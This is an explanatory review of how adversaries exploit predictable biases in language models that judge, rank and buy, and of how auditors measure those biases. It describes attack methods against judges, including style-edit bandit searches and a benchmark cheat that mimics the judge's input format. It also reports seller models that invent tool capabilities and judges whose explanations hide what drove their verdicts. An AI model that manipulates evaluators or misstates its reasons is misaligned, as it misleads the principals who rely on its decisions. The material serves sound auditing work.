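# How adversaries exploit predictable biases in language models that judge, rank and buy

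## What it means to exploit a model's bias

Language models now score answers, screen job applications, rank products, choose software services and buy goods. Their decisions depend partly on things that have little to do with merit, such as the length of a text or its place on a page. Anyone who stands to gain from a decision can look for such a bias and adjust what the model reads to exploit it. Researchers treat this as a security problem, even though the adjusted text may contain nothing false.

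*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) reports a simple case from a mock online shop where language models were the buyers. One of the eight mousepads on sale was a leather desk pad whose title named the product in five different ways before the word "waterproof". A second model, acting for the seller and instructed to invent nothing, rewrote the title from the product's feature list. The new title was shorter, moved "waterproof" forward and added the word "large" to dimensions that the old title already gave. The pad and its price stayed the same. The researchers ran 200 trials before the change and 200 after it, using the same set of shuffled page layouts, and the pad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points. The gain was 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer and 2.0 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which chance could explain. In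 three quarters of the study's pairings of product category and buying model, a single rewrite made no significant difference.

A model's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it decides, such as the shopper whose money it spends. A decision agent is a model that selects a product, supplier, source or tool for its principal. A judge model scores, compares or ranks the work of people or other models. Its principal might be an employer reviewing job applications or a company that wants to know which of two chatbots answers better.

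*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes a judge model as a function, R = P(X, C). The model P takes a set X of n items and a context C, which holds the instructions, the criteria and possibly some worked examples. It returns a result R, which can be a score, an order or a selection. Judging is pointwise when the model scores one item alone (n = 1), pairwise when it judges two (n = 2), and listwise when it judges more than two. The mousepad purchase fits this form, with eight listings as the items and one selection as the result.

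An adversary's task depends on how many items the model judges at once. In pointwise judging, the adversary only has to raise its own candidate's score. In pairwise and listwise judging, one candidate's gain is another's loss, and the order of the items can also affect the result, even if nobody edits the text.

### Bias and random error

A bias is a systematic shift in a language model's decisions caused by a feature that the principal does not value. Because the shift has a consistent direction, an adversary can learn it and use it again. A model may also judge the same item differently on two runs because of random error, or noise, which favours nobody in particular. An adversary can benefit from noise only where the rules allow resubmission until a lucky result comes up.

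More data cures noise and leaves bias in place. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, show this with a formula for the variance of a benchmark score. Suppose one judge, drawn from a panel, scores m answers to each of n questions. The variance of the average score is then

S/n + (G + E)/(n × m) + J

where S comes from differences between the questions, G from chance variation between a model's answers to the same question, E from the remaining noise, and J from differences between the judges. The first two terms shrink as the benchmark grows. J does not. When the team had five judge models score GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions marked from 1 to 10, the estimates were 0.634 for S, 0.076 for G, 0.564 for E and 0.339 for J. With one answer per question the noise terms add up to about 0.016, against 0.339 for the judge. Four times as many questions would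 cut the noise to 0.004 and leave the larger figure where it was.

J has two limits as a measure of bias. First, it measures how far each judge departs from the panel's average, so it misses any preference that all five judges share. Second, an adversary can exploit a departure only if it depends on something in the item. A judge that scores every item one point too high doesn't change the ranking.

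Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict is of limited help, because the repeated verdicts tend to be wrong together. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a correlation between errors of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of a single Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models. When the same audit reversed the order of the two answers in each pair, the more accurate of its eight judges changed their verdicts less often, but MiniMax-M2.7, one of the strongest, still changed 14.7% of them. This rate includes noise as well as bias, since a judge that guesses on close pairs will also contradict itself. An adversary can exploit only a consistent preference for one position.

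### Who can exploit a bias

Exploiting a model's bias means changing a feature that the principal does not value in order to change the model's decision. The exploiter must gain from the decision, control a feature the model responds to, and be able to predict the response. Many biases do not meet all three conditions. If a model prefers the first of two draft summaries and nobody gains from the choice, the bias leads to a worse summary, but nobody has a reason to exploit it. A seller may know that a shopping agent favours the top row of a page but be unable to exploit this because the platform sets the order.

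Being able to predict the bias is the least secure of the conditions. Allouah and colleagues found that a slight preference for the bottom row changed to a clear preference for the top row when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release. Biases also differ between models, so a trick that works on one may not work on another.

An adversary who cannot predict how a system will respond can still learn this by observing its decisions and adjusting each new attempt accordingly. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that acts as an adaptive adversary of this kind. It takes an answer, picks one of eight style changes, has a helper model apply it without changing the content, submits the result to the judge and records how much the score changed. It then favours changes that have worked on similar answers, while still trying those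 it knows little about. The program has no access to the judge's internals, and in the experiments it had 25 interactions with the judge.

Security specialists separate what an attacker can do from what an attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists capabilities that include controlling the items a model receives in use, submitting queries and reading the results, controlling the training data, and controlling the model itself. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system beyond its answers, a white-box attacker knows everything about it, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. NIST calls an attack "adaptive" if it takes account of the defences in place, but an adaptive adversary as defined above needs only the results of earlier attempts.

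The table applies the same separation to the parties around a decision. It shows the usual position of each, and particular systems will differ.

| Party | What it controls | What it can usually observe |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Wording, length and layout of its own submission | Nothing, or only the final decision |
| Seller | Title, description and price of its own listing | Its own sales and rivals' listings; sometimes rivals' sales |
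| Platform | Order of the items, labels such as "sponsored", and which details the agent sees | Every final decision, for all sellers; it can also run experiments |
| Tool developer | Name and description of its tool | How often agents call the tool; on some marketplaces, rivals' usage too |
| Model developer, as a contestant | How its model writes answers | Scores on repeated tries, where a benchmark allows them |
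| Model developer, as supplier of the judge | Training data and weights of the judge | The weights, and any score it cares to compute |

An applicant who guesses which commercial model an employer uses can buy access to that model and test applications on it, though the employer's instructions to the model remain unknown. Experiments can also give the adversary more information than a real one would have. The model that rewrote the mousepad title could see every competitor's share of purchases, which a real seller might have to estimate.

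The platform combines wide control with a full view of the outcomes. An audit that looks only at sellers will miss it.

### Telling exploitation from improvement

An edit exploits a bias if it changes the decision without changing anything the principal values. This test grew out of work on older kinds of classifier. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes the decision from the quality that the decision-maker cares about. A person who changes both has improved, while a person who changes only the decision has gamed the system. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) gives cosmetic edits to a résumé as an example of gaming.

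Miller and colleagues imagine a software company that filters applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, then applicants who contribute more to get the job also become more worth hiring. But good engineers may simply be more likely to contribute, in which case the extra contributions help applicants get an interview without improving their engineering. Records of past applicants can show the same correlation between contributions and skill either way, so telling these cases apart requires knowing what causes what. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier that rewards improvement is as hard as working out the causal structure. Auditing a judge model is easier, because the auditor can change one feature of a text, leave the substance alone and see whether the decision changes.

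A judge can reasonably use some features that have no value of their own. Miller and colleagues construct an example in which a classifier uses only a by-product of quality, yet people still improve their quality because raising both together is easier than faking the by-product. Length can work this way when a writer has to do more research to fill more pages. Once a language model can pad an essay with almost no effort from the writer, padding becomes easier than research, and a judge that favors length ends up rewarding padding.

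A seller might add the word "waterproof" to the listing for a desk pad that has always been waterproof, and a shopping agent might then start to buy the pad. An edit like this is not exploitation if it brings the agent closer to the choice that its principal would make knowing all the true and relevant facts, even if the seller made it purely for profit. This edit does so for most buyers, who want a well-informed choice and would have wanted this fact from the start. A stricter definition would say the seller gamed the agent, because the pad is no better than before, but that would be wrong for these buyers.

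It is harder to tell whether the rewritten mousepad title exploited a bias. Much of GPT-4.1's response was probably to the arrangement of the words, since nearly all the facts in the new title were already in the old one. The new title may have made those facts easier to find, but if that were the main reason for the gains, all three buying models would probably have responded similarly. Instead, the gains ranged from 2.0 to 21.8 points.

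Researchers can measure whether added claims help the buyer when they know the truth about the goods. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) set up markets of ten real data tools and ran every tool on every question beforehand to establish which tools could answer. Seller models, instructed only to get chosen more often, then rewrote the tool descriptions over many rounds. With four of the five seller models, most of the added claims matched the sample output the seller had seen, and the buying agents kept their success rate. Sellers running on the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, claimed to offer data that their sample output did not contain. The buyers' success rate on the Amazon questions then fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from picking a tool at random.

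The four milder cases still did some harm. The researchers tested each seller model on two platforms, and in seven of the ten combinations the most capable tool lost at least ten points of its share. At least five of those losses must have come in markets where the buyers did as well as before. An edit can therefore take sales from a better competitor even when it leaves the principal no worse off. An auditor needs to know both how far the edit moved decisions and how much worse off it left the principal.

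An edit that succeeds through word order or tone alone passes the test for exploitation, even though marketing of that kind is familiar and usually legal. Many people in the trade would call most of these edits ordinary marketing. Allouah and colleagues compare the mousepad rewrite to search engine optimization (SEO), the long-standing practice of editing pages to rank well in search results. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the newer name for editing one's own content so that a model-driven search or recommendation system shows it more prominently. Google (2026), announcing a guide for website owners, recommends "valuable, unique, non-commodity content" and treats established SEO practice as the foundation for its AI features. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, quotes the guide as calling such work "still SEO". Google has an interest here, since the guide describes how it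 would like websites to behave, but the view is right about the many edits that state useful facts clearly.

The word "exploitation" need not imply blame. Miller and colleagues note that "gaming" often expresses a moral judgement from the system operator's standpoint, and they cite an argument that people may legitimately exert some control over the rules used to make decisions about them. A seller who reorders a truthful title has done nothing dishonest, and if the buyer ends up with a worse product, the fault lies in the agent.

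### Neighbouring kinds of attack

Prompt injection is text that gives the model instructions, such as a hidden line in a listing that orders the agent to buy. A planted backdoor is a secret trigger that an attacker trains into a model, so the attacker creates the weakness instead of finding it. The BadJudge attack, which Yang and colleagues cite, is an example. Vote manipulation works on leaderboards where people compare chatbots. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Leaderboard Hacking* that strategic votes, prompts and extra model entries could together lift a model by up to 45 places.

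Yang and colleagues consider injections and backdoors more overt than changes in style, and therefore easier to detect. If an auditor filtered listings for hidden instructions, the new mousepad title would correctly pass, because it contains none.

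## Measuring a bias and what it is worth to an adversary

To find out whether an edit like the new mousepad title works, an auditor has to test it on the model. The results also let the auditor estimate what the edit would be worth to an adversary.

### Preparing the edits

The auditor first defines the decision being tested by writing down the exact model version, its instructions, the number of items it receives at once and the outcome to record, such as an invitation to interview or a score from 1 to 10. Changing any of these can change the bias, so the auditor keeps them fixed for the whole test.

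The next step is to list the features that outsiders can change. Length and layout are obvious candidates, and a language model can suggest others. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) showed a model 30 sample inputs from each of three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), but none of the decisions, and had it guess which attributes might affect the outcome. Tests on up to 2,500 inputs then confirmed some of the guesses. One was a formal tone, which any applicant can adopt. Two of the seven models tested, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B, approved loan applications written in a formal tone 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often, respectively, than informal versions.

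For each feature on the list, the auditor builds paired edits: two versions of the same item that differ in that feature alone. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, state the test as an equation. If s(x) is the judge's score for an answer x, and T is an edit that preserves its content and logic, an unbiased judge satisfies

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

where E is the average over many answers and calls.

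Four of the seven kinds of edit that Xu and colleagues use only attach a statement, such as a claim that the answer has been carefully revised, and leave the answer unchanged. Rewriting the answer for length or tone is riskier, because the helper model may also correct a mistake or add a fact. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) keeps its rewrites minimal for this reason. Arcuschin and colleagues had a model check each planned edit for side effects, and this check removed 42% of the candidate features.

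Human raters should then confirm that the edit leaves quality unchanged. Without this check, a judge that rewards a better answer would look biased. The raters should not know which version is the original, and the auditor should decide beforehand how large a difference in ratings would disqualify the edit. Xu and colleagues had people check their two kinds of prose rewrite and found that rated quality held.

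### Positions, repeats and intervals

Position bias is a preference for an item because of where it appears. To isolate it, an auditor can show the judge two identical answers, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) does, so that any preference must come from position. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second. The same score can measure bias toward other features when the two answers deserve a tie. In the paper's pairs for testing markdown (marks that produce headings, bold type and lists), however, the formatted answer always came first. If a judge saw the pairs only in that order, a high score could come from a preference for markdown or for the first position.

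Showing every pair in both orders separates a preference for an answer from a preference for a position. If the same answer wins both times, order made no difference. If the same position wins both times, the judge followed position, and the auditor should record which one. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports these counts for three models judging text summaries. Among the pairs where order mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 favored the first position once and the second 794 times. The counts were 27 and 273 for GPT-4o-mini, and 38 and 68 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An adversary could therefore rely on Claude Haiku 4.5's bias far more than on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

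Position bias has to be measured by swapping the options, not by repeating the question in the same order. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), judges of edited videos gave highly consistent verdicts when the order stayed the same, but win rates changed substantially when the videos were swapped. These judges favoured the video shown first, the opposite of the preference in *BayesJudge*, so the direction of the bias also needs to be measured each time.

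With more than two items, the auditor can rotate the list so that each item occupies every position once. For eight items, this means testing eight orders instead of all 40,320. Rotation mostly preserves which items are next to each other, so random shuffles are better if an item's neighbours might affect the model's choice.

Repeated calls do have a use, which is to reduce random error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the error that comes from a model answering differently each time from the error that comes from the choice of questions. For paired edits, this gives a standard error of

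√((D + P/K)/N)

for the average effect, where N is the number of items, K the number of calls per version, D the variation in the edit's true effect from item to item, and P the noise in one paired comparison. Suppose P is four times D. Going from one call to four then cuts the standard error by 37%, while even unlimited calls could cut it by only 55%. After that, only more items help.

Pairing, which compares two models' answers question by question, also reduces the gap needed for statistical significance. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two typical models must differ by 11 points without pairing and 8 points with it. Pairing and averaging repeated answers together lower the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

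When the outcome is yes or no, only the decisions that change show the direction of the bias. If an auditor submits formal and informal versions of 400 loan applications, and the model approves only the formal version in 40 cases and only the informal version in 16, the effect is (40 − 16)/400, or 6 percentage points. Its standard error is √(40 + 16 − 24²/400)/400, or 1.8 points, which gives a 95% interval from 2.4 to 9.6. Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test, which gives the probability that chance alone would split the 56 changed decisions at least this unevenly, about 0.2% in this example.

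This is strong evidence if tone was the only feature tested. An auditor who tests 50 features at the usual 5% threshold should expect two or three false alarms. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of features. The tone effect passes the resulting 0.5% threshold for 10 features but not the 0.1% threshold for 50.

### Twelve biases tested automatically

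*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2025) automates much of this procedure in a framework called CALM, which covers twelve biases. For most of them, a judge compares two answers, then compares them again after a helper model edits one of them, or after the framework changes their order or adds a line to the judge's instructions. The judge also repeats the original comparison with nothing changed.

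Two rates summarise the outcome for nine of the biases. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit, and the consistency rate is the share that stay the same when the judge repeats the task without the edit. The difference between them estimates the edit's effect beyond noise. The table gives the range across the six judges, all 2024 models.

| What CALM changed | Where | Verdicts unchanged | Gap to a plain repeat, in points |
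|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the two answers | Order | 57–83% | 4–34 |
| Padding added to the weaker answer | Answer | 88–98% | 2–11 |
| Invented citation | Answer | 66–87% | 1–24 |
| Emotional tone | Answer | 65–80% | 19–34 |
| Claim that most people prefer one answer | Instructions | 61–79% | 13–31 |
| Irrelevant remark about one answer's author | Instructions | 71–88% | 4–19 |

The gap between a judge's robustness rate, the share of verdicts it keeps after a biasing change, and the share it keeps when nothing changes matters more than the robustness rate itself. GPT-4-Turbo kept 84.6% of its verdicts when CALM added invented citations and 85.6% when nothing changed. The first figure alone would suggest a serious weakness, but the citation test used 150 pairs, so a rate near 85% has a margin of error of about six points either way, and a one-point gap is no evidence of bias.

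Ye and colleagues conclude that bias is more pronounced in their 439 preference pairs than in their 500 factual pairs, where the two answers differ more clearly in quality. The gaps don't support this conclusion, because after accounting for plain repeats, four of the six judges have a larger average gap on the factual pairs. The study also tested each bias on only one kind of pair, so the effect of the pairs can't be separated from that of the biases.

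The direction of a change matters as much to an adversary as its size, but neither rate shows the direction. Emotional tone produced the largest gaps, but mostly because it made answers lose. The judges kept only 24% to 64% of their verdicts when the helper model added fear to the better answer, compared with 92% to 99% when it added fear to the weaker one. An adversary could use this bias only by taking emotion out of its own text. The padding test is more relevant because the weaker answer was the one padded, and most of the changed verdicts were wins that answer did not deserve.

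How much an adversary can exploit a bias also depends on which text it can edit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed 39% of its verdicts when its instructions included a claim about majority opinion, but a seller or applicant can't normally write those instructions. Xu and colleagues attach such claims to the answer, where an adversary could put them. Across their seven judges, unfavourable cues brought large penalties, while favourable ones had smaller effects. A party that can label its rivals' work, such as a platform, may therefore have more power than one that can only praise its own.

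CALM's human check shows how hard it is to edit an answer to test one bias without introducing another. Five students found that all of the padded answers were longer, as intended, but that only 92.8% were free of other bias. The remaining 7% is about as large as the effect of padding on several judges, so an auditor would need to check whether the verdicts that changed were for the faulty edits.

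### Why reading explanations is not enough

Many judges explain their verdicts, and reading the explanations takes much less work than running paired edits. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether such explanations mention the cues that affected the verdict. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of questions with long explanatory answers, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better text in each pair and gave a brief reason.

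Each text came with a one-sentence label giving its source (a human, a human expert, a language model or unknown) or its date (1950 or 2025). The researchers then swapped the two labels and left the texts in place. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% after the swap, a shift of 30 points. Swapping the "unknown" and "expert" labels produced a shift of 18 points. Gemini's largest shift was 22 points, when the human and language-model labels on stories were swapped.

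None of the explanations mentioned a label as a reason. Both models wrote about qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

Marioriyad and colleagues give no intervals, but chance is very unlikely to explain the 30-point shift. If only 30 verdicts changed, all in the same direction, the 95% interval would run from about 21 to 39 points. With 100 pairs, a net shift of five points or less cannot be statistically significant at the 5% level, even if no verdict moved the other way, and 7 of the 17 comparisons fall in that range. But the labels ranked in the same order with both judges and both sets of texts, which makes pure chance less likely.

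The test also made it harder for the model to explain its choice accurately, because the requested format put the choice before the reason. Arcuschin and colleagues studied models that reason before deciding and still found that they left out factors that affected their decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence gave the applicant a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed such factors far more often. CALM's case studies also include judges that openly preferred answers with invented citations.

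Explanations are therefore a good source of features to test, but a judge may still be biased by a feature its explanations never mention. A human reviewer who reads the reasons for each decision also won't reliably notice that someone is steering the judge, so an auditor needs the paired decisions themselves.

### From an effect to a share of decisions

An effect in points depends on where the item started, since an option that already wins 95% of the time has little left to gain. The conditional logit gives a measure that carries over from one starting point to another. It assigns each option i a utility U, which is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a coefficient, and a constant for the option's general appeal. The probability that the model chooses option i is

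P(i) = exp(U_i) / Σ exp(U_j)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the options shown.

If eight options each have a utility of 0, each has a term of exp(0) = 1 and is chosen 1/8 of the time, or 12.5%. If one option gains a feature with a coefficient of 1.0, its term becomes exp(1) = 2.72 and its share rises to 2.72/(2.72 + 7), or 28%. The other seven fall to 10.3% each.

The same coefficient has a different effect at other starting probabilities. An option that starts at 1% rises to 2.7%, and one that starts at 50% rises to 73%. An edit moves close contests by the most percentage points, so an audit of easy cases will make the bias look harmless.

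To estimate the coefficients, the auditor records many choices and uses standard software to find the values that make those choices most probable. The features must vary at random. If good products usually appear in the top row, a preference for quality will look like a preference for the top row. Allouah and colleagues generated 500 random scenarios for each product category, varying position, labels, price, rating and number of reviews independently. The top-row coefficients ranged from about 0.3 to 1.2 across three shopping agents, so 1.0 is a realistic figure.

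A known weakness of the model is that it makes every rival lose the same proportion of its share. In practice, an edited desk pad might take most of its new sales from the only other leather pad. An auditor who wants to know which competitor suffers should also look at the observed shares.

### From a share to money

The adversary's gain is

N × Δp × m − C

where N is the number of decisions the edit affects, Δp the change in the probability of selection, m the profit on each selection, and C the cost of finding and making the edit, including any expected penalty. Suppose shopping agents make 10,000 purchases a month in the category with eight equal options, and the seller earns $4 on each sale. The rise from 12.5% to 28% is 15.5 points, which brings about 1,550 extra sales and $6,200 a month. If the edit cost $200, it paid for itself in a day.

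The formula also gives the smallest gain worth pursuing, C/(N × m). Here it is $200/$40,000, or half a percentage point in the first month. Most audits are too small to detect an effect of that size. With 200 runs per version, as in the mousepad experiment, the margin of error for an option that starts at 12.5% is about 6.5 points before any benefit from pairing. Reducing it to half a point would take more than 30,000 runs per version. An edit may therefore be profitable even when a small test shows no significant effect, though the seller will find it equally hard to tell whether the edit worked.

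Allouah and colleagues also express a bias as an equivalent price increase. If utility falls by 2 × ln(price), a feature with a coefficient of 1.0 offsets a price increase by a factor of exp(1.0/2), or about 1.65. A seller that adds the feature could charge 65% more and keep its original share, so the bias would directly cost the shopper money.

These gains may not last. If all eight sellers make the same edit, every utility rises by 1.0, every share returns to 12.5%, and each seller is $200 poorer. A new model version can also suddenly remove the bias. For a job applicant, N is usually 1 and the value comes from a single interview, so only a very cheap edit makes sense, such as having a language model pad the application.

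### The best of many edits

An average bias can badly understate the risk, because an adversary tries many edits and keeps the best. If 25 edits to one listing have true effects on a judge's score that average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, an audit that reports only the average will show no bias. But the largest of 25 values drawn from a normal distribution is on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, so an adversary who could measure each effect exactly would gain about 0.6 points.

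Noise creates the opposite error. If none of the 25 edits has any effect but the judge's scores vary from call to call with a standard deviation of 0.4, the highest score will still be about 0.8 points above the mean. An auditor who searches for a successful attack and reports its winning score will therefore find a bias in a judge that has none. Yang and colleagues' program also keeps the best-scoring versions and counts any strictly higher score as a success, so results of this kind need checking with new calls to the judge.

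In most real tests, both errors are present. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for separating them. Let s be the standard deviation of the true effects, e the standard deviation of the noise, and k the expected maximum of a set of standard normal values, one for each edit tested (1.97 for 25 edits). On average, the winner's measured lead over the mean edit is k × √(s² + e²), and a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real.

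With s = 0.3 and e = 0.4, the winner appears to lead by 0.98 points, but only 36% of that is real, so the adversary gained 0.35 points. The audit that reported the average found 0, and the one that reported the winning score found 0.98. Scoring each edit four times would halve the noise and raise the real gain to 0.49 points, so a patient adversary gets both a larger gain and a more accurate estimate of it. These figures are only a guide, because the formula assumes normal distributions and edits chosen in one batch, while an adaptive adversary builds each edit on the last.

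Hu and Tang tested their formula on a related problem, in which language models rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best on a small set of questions. When the set had 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on 600 unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

An auditor can correct this overstatement by choosing the winning edit first, then scoring both it and the original again with fresh calls and ignoring the scores that decided the choice. New calls and new page layouts are enough for a claim about one listing, but a claim that the edit works in general also requires listings that played no part in the search. The second measurement still needs its own uncertainty interval. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring on 64 unused questions removed the average overstatement, but individual estimates were still off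 by about 6 points.

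## Testing whether style and wording can raise a judge's score

Verbosity bias, a preference for longer text at equal quality, was one of the first biases that benchmark designers tried to correct. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a judge model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Its designers added a correction for length in 2024. Later that year, a test entry that gave the same irrelevant reply to every instruction reached a length-corrected win rate of 86.5%.

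### Length control and the constant reply

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the correction, and *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on training methods, summarises how it works. For each chatbot, a regression predicts the judge's verdicts from the chatbot, the instruction and the difference in length. In outline,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × d + c

where p is the probability that the chatbot wins, a depends on the chatbot, d is how much longer its answer is than the reference answer, b measures the judge's response to length, and c depends on the instruction. The length-controlled win rate is the average of p with d set to zero. If a chatbot wins 60% of the time and its extra length adds 0.5 to the right-hand side, the corrected figure is about 48%.

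The correction brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between two chatbots' answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.98.

Human voters have style preferences too. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported that the Chatbot Arena ranking changed when its operators controlled for length and markdown. They later also controlled for emoji and emotional tone (LMArena, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). The operator, now called Arena, warns that this analysis is observational. If cheerful answers also tend to be better, controlling for tone removes some real quality along with the style.

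Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) devised the constant reply in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. They first tried replies that praised themselves or asked the judge, a version of GPT-4, to choose them, but these had win rates below 1%. They then wrote a reply that imitated the format in which the judge receives answers. The judge treated a fake comparison inside the reply as the real one, and the length-controlled win rate rose to 76.8%. Adding characters found by an automated search to the start of the reply raised the rate to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best chatbot with a verified score.

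The length correction raised the fake entry's win rates, which were 59.5% and 76.9% before correction, because the reply was short and the correction compensates for the advantage that longer replies have.

This attack worked by confusing the judge about which text was the answer, which makes it closer to prompt injection than to exploiting a style bias. Correcting for more style features doesn't stop it. The failure of the self-praising replies is more useful to an auditor of style, because it suggests that wording alone can't make an answer with no relevant content beat a good one, so a fair test of style has to start from competent answers.

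### Searching for the edits that pay

Yang and colleagues' adaptive program, BITE, starts from competent answers written by GPT-4.1-mini. It can make eight kinds of edits: pad the answer, add markdown, add an emoji, convert the text to JSON (a format for structured data), make the tone more cheerful, insert an irrelevant detail, add an invented citation, or claim that other people rate the answer highly.

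BITE chooses among them with a contextual bandit, a procedure for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, using information about the case at hand. The information here is the question and the current answer, which BITE converts into a list of numbers, x. In each round it picks the edit b with the highest value of

x·θ_b + α√(x·A_b⁻¹·x)

The first term is the gain in score that BITE predicts for the edit, using weights θ_b that it learned from earlier rounds. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix A_b records the answers on which BITE has already tried the edit, so the bonus shrinks as BITE tries the edit on more answers similar to the current one. The constant α sets how much the bonus counts.

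Suppose padding has a predicted gain of 0.4 points and a bonus of 0.1, while emoji have a predicted gain of 0.2 and a bonus of 0.5 because BITE has hardly tried them. BITE tries an emoji next, since the emoji total of 0.7 is higher than the padding total of 0.5. If the score doesn't rise, both the prediction and the bonus for emoji fall, and padding may become the better choice.

Each round starts from one of the three best answers so far, chosen at random, so edits can accumulate. The result is the highest-scoring version after 25 rounds.

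Yang and colleagues report success rates above 65% and average gains of one to two points on a nine-point scale. In pointwise judging, more than 90% of attacks raised the score by at least a point. In pairwise judging, where success meant turning the verdict in BITE's favour, 65% to 79% of attacks succeeded.

The table shows the average gain in points for pointwise judging, separately for factual and open-ended questions. Arena-Hard is a second chatbot benchmark. The first row is a single rewrite for fluency and clarity, and the other methods kept the best result of 25 rounds.

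| Method | AlpacaEval, factual | AlpacaEval, open-ended | Arena-Hard, factual | Arena-Hard, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rewrite | 1.38 | 0.90 | 2.17 | 1.25 |
| Repeated rewrites | 1.86 | 1.09 | 3.02 | 1.66 |
| Random style edits | 2.73 | 1.81 | 3.70 | 2.18 |
| BITE | 2.85 | 1.85 | 3.82 | 2.27 |

The gains were larger on factual questions than on open-ended ones, even though style should matter less when an answer is either right or wrong.

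### How much of the gain would last

Most of the gain required no learning. Random edits achieved 96% to 98% of BITE's gain in the table. In a case study on reviews of research papers, with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the average score rose from 5.67 to 7.31 with random edits and to 7.63 with the learned policy, so random edits produced 84% of the gain. An adversary can therefore do without the bandit and use only a list of edits, a helper model and 25 tries at the judge.

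According to the appendix, the program in Yang and colleagues' case study edited AI-written reviews of papers, not the papers themselves. The case study is therefore narrower than their warning that authors could inflate the scores of their own submissions. The gains were about two points with DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges, and half a point or less with the other three.

BITE's procedure does not rescore the winning answer, so its reported gains include some luck. In the table's other rows, a single rewrite, which leaves little room for luck, still gained 0.9 to 2.2 points. That is about half of BITE's gain, although some of it may be a fair reward for clearer writing. Repeated rewrites and random style edits each had 25 chances at a lucky score, but the style edits gained 0.5 to 0.9 points more than the repeated rewrites. Style therefore probably has a real effect, but its size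 under fresh scoring is unknown.

Yang and colleagues describe the edits as preserving meaning, but that is less accurate for the two that add false statements, the invented citation and the claim about other people's ratings. GPT-5 rated how well each kind of edit kept the original meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1. Padding and JSON scored 1.00, the cheerful tone 0.89 and the invented citation 0.72.

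A second check used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, to compare the finished answers with the originals. The average similarity was above 0.9 on both benchmarks. But embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, so one false citation in a long answer would hardly change them. Neither check used human raters.

Another experiment gives indirect evidence. A helper model rewrote all the answers to remove their style, and the score gap between the edited and original answers shrank from 2.2 points to 0.4 on AlpacaEval and from 2.4 to 0.1 on Arena-Hard. If the edits had added useful content, more of the gap should have remained. But the judge also scored the rewritten answers afresh, which would have removed any part of the gap that came from lucky scores.

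The five judges were o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. They all date from 2024 or 2025, so the gains may not carry over to newer models.

### Preferences that judges share and preferences they don't

To find out which features each judge rewarded, Yang and colleagues measured 18 features of the edited answers, such as length, readability and the number of emoji. They then fitted a separate regression for each judge:

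Δs = β₀ + Σ β_j × Δf_j + error

Here Δs is the change in score from the original answer, Δf_j is the change in feature j, and β_j is the judge's apparent response to that feature. Length and italics had positive coefficients with all five judges. Other features had positive coefficients with some judges and negative ones with others. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B rewarded special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 penalised them.

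These coefficients only suggest which features to test with paired edits, because several features often change at once. Padding, for instance, can add paragraphs as well as words.

Most of the winning answers failed when Yang and colleagues submitted them to a different judge. DeepSeek-R1 was the easiest judge to fool with answers optimised for another model. Qwen3-235B was hard to fool in this way, but answers optimised for it worked comparatively well on other judges.

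Yang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to differences in what the judges score highly, which fits the regression. Luck would produce the same pattern, since a lucky score from one judge won't repeat with another. Their analysis can't separate the two explanations because it counts success on the original judge as 100% by definition. Rescoring the winners with both the original judge and the new one would show which explanation is right.

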